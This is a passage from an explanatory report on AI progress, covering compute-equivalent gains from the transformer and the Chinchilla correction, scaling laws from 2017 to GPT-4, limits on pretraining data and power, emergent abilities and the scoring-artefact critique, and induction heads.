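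Adding estimates from other studies brought the total to about 76-fold. These covered better data, better ways of cutting text into pieces, and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The earlier estimate was 290 times as large.

The gap could close if the gain from some methods grows with compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues let the compute-equivalent gain vary with the amount of compute instead of treating it as a fixed number. They trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. All of them learned from the same collection of web text. For each design, the researchers fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

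L − 1.9 = A·C⁻ᵃ

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a sets how fast the rest falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the current one. With ten times the compute, the removable loss falls by about 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a current transformer. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the changes since 2017 cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a nearly constant factor. The change from LSTM to transformer made the loss fall faster with each increase in compute.

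The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because their curves have different slopes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a removable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. The fitted exponents imply that the advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

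### The accounting

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and combined the gains from 2012 onwards. The gains multiply, so the table also gives them in doublings, which can be added, apart from rounding differences.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 |
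| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

The first two rows, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction of 2022, account for 88% of the doublings, and the transformer alone for 72%. The benefit of the Chinchilla correction also changes with scale. These percentages are shares of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct. Reaching 22,000-fold would take a further 6.5-fold gain, which they suggest could come from better data, many small improvements they did not test, or errors in the slopes.

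The remaining gap is probably larger than that. Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000-fold as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but the 2024 study calculated it from 2014. At one halving every eight months, the gain over the eleven years from 2012 would be about 90,000-fold, so the reconstruction falls short by a factor of nearly 30 over the same period.

### How well the accounting holds up

The weakest part is the extrapolation. At a loss of 5.3, a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 1 in 200, which is very poor by current standards. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the 22,000-fold estimate, objects that the experiments stop at least five orders of magnitude short of the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues first applied the results. Even the 29-fold figure seems to need some extrapolation. On the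 fitted curve, an LSTM reaches the stricter threshold at roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, but the largest LSTM in the study, trained on 40 pieces of text per parameter, would have used only about 10¹⁷.

Small errors in slope become large errors in the estimated gain over such distances. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The total also fell from 6,930-fold in an earlier version of their paper to 3,360-fold in the current one, and the advantage at 2017 compute fell from 91-fold to 77-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the reconstructed gain in all these tests, so the ranking of causes is more stable than the total.

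The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had a single layer. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested, but nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as thoroughly as transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap. They trained the LSTM by passing error signals back through only 32 pieces of text at a time, while the transformer could connect all 128 in a sequence. But 128 pieces is very short, and transformers tend to gain more from long texts. These two choices bias the result in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which matters more.

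Other estimates of the transformer's gain offer a partial check. Ho and colleagues put it at 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, but their equation could hardly have detected an advantage that grows with scale, because in it a transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every size. The resulting gain rises only from 6.6-fold at 10²² operations to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. Hernandez and Brown, who measured the decline in compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less compute, though that figure includes three years of other improvements. Gundlach and colleagues also cite *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Sanderson and colleagues, which puts the gain at 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ operations.

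Together, these estimates suggest that the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 20 to 80 at the scale of leading 2017 models. If efficiency doubles every eight months, that equals about three to four years of algorithmic progress. The eight-month rate includes the transformer's own effect, so the jump would equal more years of progress at the pre-2017 pace.

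The 22,000-fold target is also uncertain. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the equation behind it treats all models published at the same time as equally efficient. If companies with better methods often choose smaller datasets because they can lead without large ones, large datasets will be more common among less efficient companies. Extra data will then seem to help less than it does, and the fit will wrongly attribute the difference to better methods over time. If the best companies also use the most data, the fit will attribute too little to better methods.

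Whitfill is not certain which case holds, but offers one piece of evidence. The exponent β, which measures the benefit of more data, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed and only 0.04 in the 2024 study. A first-pass correction would make the yearly rate of progress about nine times slower. If it applied to everything, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold, less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found even with tiny models. The full correction is therefore probably too large, and Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Still, Epoch AI accepts that the objection could be "quite a devastating rebuttal". The later index study by Ho and colleagues could not determine whether gains depend on scale, because its starting models covered too narrow a range of compute.

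Better data could explain part of what remains. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that recent models were trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text designed to raise benchmark scores, while older ones were trained mostly on random web pages. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of a publicly known training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

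All of these recipes used transformers, so the experiment does not measure the effect of introducing the transformer in 2017. It does support the finding that later changes to the network saved relatively little compute. Patel and Han caution that better data may help small models more than large ones, and that many changes to the network were valuable mainly because they kept large training runs from failing. Experiments at this scale would not measure either benefit accurately.

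### A few large steps or many small ones

The evidence suggests that network design has improved in a few large steps. One design change appears to outweigh all the later refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, though the exact size of its effect is uncertain. Data seems to have improved in smaller steps, with gains averaging about 1.5-fold a year in Patel and Han's experiment. The gains were uneven, and one famous dataset, the Pile, did worse than its predecessor.

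A large improvement in method can raise performance gradually. If a new method reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, performance would jump once and then improve at the same pace as before. But the transformer's advantage seems to grow with compute, and the compute used to train notable models has been growing about fourfold a year. Under those conditions, a single invention speeds up apparent algorithmic progress for years, even if nothing else is invented. Ho and colleagues found a hint of such a change in their 2024 study. When they allowed the rate of progress to shift at the start of a chosen year, progress was clearly faster after 2017, while choosing other years made little difference. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and their test could easily have missed a moderate one.

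For the same reason, the measured rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend is partly forecasting how much companies will spend on compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the effect with figures from the earlier version of the paper. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months between 2017 and 2025 instead of every 7, and nearly all of that slower progress would still have come from the transformer.

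The advantage of mixture of experts may not be constant. Forethought cites two studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grew with compute. If they are right, there were more than two large steps. But Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, so growing compute can't explain all the progress, and better data explains these recent improvements more easily.

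An advance like the transformer is hard to recognise early because its advantage is smallest in the low-compute experiments that researchers run first. A single test at 10¹⁵ operations would have shown a several-fold gain, which is good but does not suggest a new era. Tests at several scales would have been more informative, since they could have shown the advantage growing with compute. Forethought adds that such a method eventually becomes hard to miss as compute grows, and that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would easily have beaten an LSTM. On this argument, someone would have found the transformer within some years of 2017 even if the Google team had not, but the argument can't be used to predict the year or the design.

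## Scaling laws and large training runs, 2020 to 2023

From 2020, companies trained transformers with far more compute than before, partly because researchers had found that loss falls smoothly as training runs grow. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, the compute used to train OpenAI's leading language models grew roughly 10,000-fold. Researchers predicted the loss very accurately, but had much less success predicting which skills a lower loss would bring.

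### Evidence before 2020

At the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data. The experiments covered translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields, the error followed a power law:

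ε(m) = α·mᵝ

Here ε is the error on new examples, m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the problem, and β is a negative exponent that sets how fast the error falls. A power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Earlier theory mostly predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, but the measured values were between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation, β was −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8.5%, compared with 29% for a β of −0.5.

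Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the whole error line but did not make it steeper. The steeper curve that Gundlach and colleagues later measured for the transformer would be an exception. Hestness and colleagues wrote that new designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and they recommended more data and computing as the less risky route.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton had reached a similar view from the history of AI research. In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that "general methods that leverage computation" had proved the most effective over 70 years. That claim is weaker than saying that scale alone would be enough, and Sutton gave no curve for calculating the benefit of a larger budget.

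### The scaling laws of 2020

Such a curve for transformers appeared in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. They fitted three scaling laws:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

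L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute when it is split optimally between model size and data. Each law applies when the other quantities are not limiting the model's performance. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c set the height of each curve, depend on how the text is split into tokens, and have no deeper meaning.

Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by 16%, and ten times as much data lowers it by 20%. Halving the loss requires 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. The table applies the compute law with the fitted constant of 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

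| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 8.6 × 10²² | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.68 | 19% |

The scaling law predicts loss from compute, so estimating when a model will reach a given loss also requires a forecast of spending. If compute grows about fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months and a million-fold increase about ten years.

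The shape of the network had little effect on loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. But loss falls so slowly with added compute that closing a 3% gap takes about 1.8 times as much.

Nobody had derived these laws from theory. Kaplan and colleagues called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious", and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. The only reason to expect the trends to continue was that they had held over eight orders of magnitude in compute.

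Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their own laws had to fail. They recommended increasing the data so slowly as compute grew that, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away, though their estimate was uncertain by a factor of about ten in either direction. Four months later, OpenAI described a model trained with more than a third of that compute.

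### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, was the largest of a set of transformers that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text. The models ranged from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. According to *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020), GPT-2 achieved the best results known at the time on seven of eight datasets without training on the specific tasks.

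| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | not disclosed |
| Training compute (FLOP) | roughly 10²¹ | 3 × 10²³ | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Natural Questions (factual questions), no examples | 4% | 14.6% | – |
| CoQA (questions about a text), no examples | 55 | 81.5 | – |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending), with examples | – | 79.3% | 95.3% |
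| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), with examples | – | 43.9% | 86.4% |

The compute figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 are outside estimates, and the one for GPT-4 comes from Epoch AI. GPT-3's follows from a rule of thumb that Kaplan and colleagues also used:

C ≈ 6ND

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to process the token, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

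### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually gave a language model further training for each task, as they did with GPT and BERT. This fine-tuning took thousands or hundreds of thousands of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead put the examples in the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model to continue. If the prompt is "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", the earlier pairs make an opposite the most probable continuation, so a model that predicts text well writes "dry". The model's parameters don't change, so the next user can give the same model a different task. GPT-3's prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, which was typically enough for 10 to 100 examples.

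LAMBADA, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage, shows the effect. The previous record was 68.0%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples, 72.5% with one example, and 86.4% with several examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. This format made clear that the answer had to be a single word. It lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points, so the ability to use examples grew with model size.

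The LAMBADA result also countered a recent objection to scaling. A paper from earlier in 2020, which Brown and colleagues quote, noted that doubling the size of a leading model had added only 1.5 points on this test, and concluded that expanding hardware and data "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward".

GPT-3 still trailed fine-tuned models on other tests. With examples in the prompt, it answered 29.9% of Natural Questions correctly, against 36.6% for the best fine-tuned model that also answered without looking up documents. It did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A bug had left some test material in the training data, although Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference on most tests. They did not settle whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in training.

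### A jump in method or in spending

GPT-3 was probably mainly a jump in spending. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's, and Brown and colleagues describe their approach as "relatively straightforward scaling up". The power law relating loss to compute continued to hold over two more orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure. Anyone who knew the law and OpenAI's budget could have predicted GPT-3's loss fairly well.

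Even the jump in size was modest by the standards of the time. The largest language models listed by Brown and colleagues grew from 100 million parameters in June 2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, doubling about every 2.7 months. GPT-3, released three months later, was ten times larger. At the earlier rate, that growth would have taken about nine months, so GPT-3 was roughly six months ahead of the trend in model size. Compute would be a better measure, but comparable figures for all these models are harder to find.

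The case for calling this a new method rests on what people could do with the model. One set of parameters now handled translation, arithmetic and factual questions, and people could set it a new task with a few lines of text instead of a new dataset. The loss curve did not show that these abilities would appear. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as smooth economic growth does not reveal the particular inventions behind it.

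GPT-2 could already do tasks from instructions and examples in its prompt before 2020, but it did them badly, answering only 4% of Natural Questions correctly. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that this ability would improve with scale, as the loss did, and trained GPT-3 to find out. GPT-3 seems best described as a jump in spending that made a known but weak method useful. Brown and colleagues foresaw the direction of the change but had no formula for its size. Some skills, such as three-digit arithmetic, also appeared abruptly as models grew.

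### The Chinchilla correction

Developers also used the scaling laws to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data, but Kaplan and colleagues had mistakenly recommended too little data. For ten times the compute, they advised a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice with Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and MT-NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model with 530 billion. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens or fewer, no more than GPT-3.

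Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer. They estimated the best division in three ways. One was to fix the model sizes, vary the length of training and pick out the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the model size within each. The loss formed a valley, because a model that is too small can't make use of the data and one that is too large sees too little of it. The third was to fit a single equation to all the results:

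L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, the second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. The table gives the exponents that describe how the best model size and amount of data grow with compute.

| Method | Model size grows as | Data grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |
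| Lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Single equation | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |

Model size and data should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. In practice, the best ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N², so the best size is N ≈ √(C/120). For GPT-3's compute, that is about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. GPT-3 was more than three times that size and was trained on less than a third of that data.

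The earlier error came largely from the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers lower it towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and used measurements from partway through as the loss of shorter runs. These measurements came before the final reduction in the learning rate, so the loss was higher than it would have been in short runs with their own schedules. The distortion was greatest at small budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really does. Kaplan and colleagues had checked that the schedule hardly affected fully trained models, but they recommended stopping well before that point.

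Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers, when they counted parameters. According to work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, this omission also distorted the exponents. It matters more in small models, and many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters. In a model with 2 layers and lists of 128 numbers, the table has about 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network only 0.4 million, while in a model of GPT-2's shape the table is about 5% of the total.

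Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
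| LAMBADA | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only 4 of the 57 MMLU subjects, and it took less compute to run. The comparison is imperfect because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer, the data mix and the tokenizer, and they had only these two runs at large scale. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published version of the single equation fits the reconstructed data poorly. The advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion has held up better, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as reproduced and robust.

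Chinchilla needed no new invention or larger budget, so someone could have made the correction in 2020. Hestness and colleagues had already found in 2017 that data should grow faster than model size, and Kaplan and colleagues noted the disagreement in their own paper. They also found a contradiction between their compute and data laws, which came from letting data grow so slowly. Developers nevertheless trained oversized models for about two years, perhaps because the experiments needed to find the error were expensive.

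A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company also pays to run its model for users. A smaller model must train for longer and costs more to bring to a given loss, but it costs less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists about 143 tokens per parameter for LLaMA-1 7B, a Meta model from 2023, and about 1,875 for LLaMA-3 8B from 2024. By the rule of thumb, LLaMA-3 8B took slightly more training compute than Chinchilla, with less than an eighth of the parameters.

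### Predicting GPT-4

Large training runs are too expensive to repeat, so OpenAI wanted to know how GPT-4 would turn out before paying for the whole run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained small models with the same methods and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. This floor matters when extrapolating far beyond the small runs. Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28, and the floor is 1.00. The removable part falls by 20% each time, from 2.00 to 1.60 to 1.28. After four more tenfold steps it is 0.52, for a total loss of 1.52. If we ignored the floor and assumed that total loss would keep falling by about 12% per step, as it did in the last one, we would predict 1.35, which is much too optimistic.

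Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on some of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It fitted a curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it used no results from the run itself. The final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

The company also predicted a skill, the writing of short programs in HumanEval, a set of Python problems. It used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

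−average of log(pass rate) = α·C⁻ᵏ

If a model solves every problem 10% of the time, the left side is 2.3. Using enough compute to halve the left side would raise the pass rate to 32%. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for the group whose results it published in full and nearly as accurate for most others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only for problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

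OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's performance is the best example so far of researchers foreseeing how a large AI system would perform, but they already knew the design, the data and the planned compute, and estimated only one further number. An outsider in 2020 could not have used the same curve to predict that GPT-4 would arrive in 2023. Outsiders also can't fully check the prediction, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and compute and scaled the published charts so that GPT-4's compute equals one.

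OpenAI's report gives no advance predictions for the exams that attracted most of the attention. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5, much more in some tests than in others, and this unevenness could not have been predicted from a single loss figure. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of human test-takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. But both got 2 out of 5 on the AP English Literature exam, and both ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming on the site Codeforces.

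One trend reversed with GPT-4. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, so extending that trend would have predicted a poor result, but GPT-4 did very well. OpenAI writes that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

### Pretraining in 2025 and 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that using more compute in initial training still improves models' capabilities, but that gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply afterwards.

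OpenAI's releases in 2025 illustrate the change. GPT-4.5, released in February, was the company's largest model at the time and relied mainly on more pretraining. GPT-5 followed in August and was much stronger at mathematics and programming, yet Epoch AI estimated that it had probably taken less total training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more effort into training it to reason. This is consistent with the scaling laws, which predict loss, not whether another method would improve a model more for the same money. Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary, because training models to reason would soon need very large amounts of compute as well.

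Whether pretraining can keep growing depends on data, power and money. At 20 tokens per parameter, the data needed grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fourfold each year, the data needed doubles. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. One pass through that stock would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters at that ratio and would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, more than a thousand times GPT-4's estimated compute. At LLaMA-3 8B's much higher ratio of tokens to parameters, however, the text would run out at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 14 times GPT-4's estimated compute.

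Epoch AI concluded in a 2024 study of the limits to scaling that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest constraint. By the Chinchilla rule, such a run would need about 800 trillion tokens, well above the amount of text available. Epoch AI expected images, video and repeated use of the same text to fill the gap, but whether they can is less certain than the supply of text.

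Cost seems less likely to prevent the next few increases in compute. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars each by 2027. That is a small part of the hundreds of billions that developers have announced for data centres, according to Bengio and colleagues, although those centres also have to serve customers. The return on each increase is a harder question for investors. Under the 2020 scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11% but costs roughly ten times as much as the previous one, unless chips become cheaper.

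## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

A language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, but some skills seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size. Critics argue that many of these jumps result from strict scoring and that the underlying skills improve gradually.

### Skills that appear at a certain scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability **emergent** if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The score stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes, then rises well above chance.

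GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2.3 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Models needed about a hundred times more compute to beat chance on Word in Context, which tests whether they can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, a Google model without that change, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

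| Skill | Models | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Maths word problems, with step-by-step examples in the prompt | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
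| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

For the two LaMDA entries, the table gives the scale at which the technique began to help, and they show how much a threshold depends on the method. Writing out the steps helped a model with 40 million parameters add eight-digit numbers, while GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters to add three-digit numbers without that help. Data and design matter too. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues therefore don't claim that any skill requires a specific scale.

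It is also hard to tell how abrupt these changes were, because developers train only a few sizes of each model. PaLM's training compute rose roughly tenfold between the versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, and nobody tested the sizes in between.

### How strict scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose that a test gives credit only if every token of an answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability

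success ≈ pᴸ

The table applies this to answers of ten tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model answers correctly about once in a thousand attempts, so it would most likely score zero on a 100-question test.

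Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size when the answers had four or five digits. The same outputs improved smoothly when the researchers instead counted the corrections needed to turn each answer into the right one. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Errors on different digits are not really independent, but accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

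Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-bench. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This count is weak evidence, since it depends on how often the tasks use those rules. Rescoring the same outputs is a better test, and when the researchers did this for LaMDA with a continuous measure, the jumps disappeared. They also produced a jump on purpose in networks that read handwritten digits. These networks improve smoothly as they grow, but they appear to gain a new ability if they get credit only for classifying a whole set of digits correctly.

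### The cases that survive

Strict scoring explains the arithmetic cases well. It is less convincing for multiple-choice tests, where a single letter is enough for a correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score as their continuous measure for LaMDA. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. A model that puts 70% on one of four options at random and 10% on each of the rest has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it learns to put 25% on every option, the score improves to 0.75, although the model is still no better than chance at picking the right answer.

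Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found this pattern on the MMLU exam questions and C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart. The Brier score improved early in training but got no better than 0.75, the score for uninformed guessing, until the model's loss fell below a threshold. The probability of the correct answer also began to rise only then. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence against a jump unless it starts below the score for uninformed guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also used a probability-based measure and found jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

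But the skill that appears suddenly may be a modest one. Small models can fail MMLU, the multiple-choice test, because they don't respond with one of the four letters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes jumps in MMLU scores to learning this format. A model may therefore have learned many of the answers before its score rises.

Other jumps follow from the structure of the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Changing how the task is scored doesn't remove this requirement. This shows that real thresholds are possible, though not that they are common in practical tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accept that some abilities may appear abruptly.

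Even a jump that comes from how a task is scored can matter to users. If a program needs ten correct steps to run, a model that gets nine right on average is much less useful than one that almost never errs. Smooth progress on each step then makes the model abruptly more useful, but a forecaster who measures the steps can predict the change.

### Induction heads

Skills can also appear suddenly within a single training run, without any change in the network's size. The best-known case is the **induction head**, an attention operation that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Anna Kowalski" and "Anna" comes up again, the head finds the earlier "Anna", looks up the word that followed it and makes "Kowalski" more likely. This typically takes two layers. Attention in the first layer gives each word information about the word before it, and attention in the second searches for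 a word that came after "Anna". Induction heads help a model learn from examples in its prompt.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads formed during a short window of training, in which the models also abruptly became better at using their context. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the window, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. However, the models became worse at predicting the next word when a word from earlier in the text reappeared with a different word after it, as when "Anna Petrova" follows "Anna Kowalski".

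The two changes happen together, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a more direct test on small transformers that had to copy the right label from examples in their context. Their loss suddenly fell to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. When the researchers then cut the direct connection between the first layer's attention heads and the output, accuracy fell only to 99.98%, so the second layer was producing the answers. The first layer's direct contribution had mattered earlier in training, which suggests the network had replaced a cruder method with a better one.

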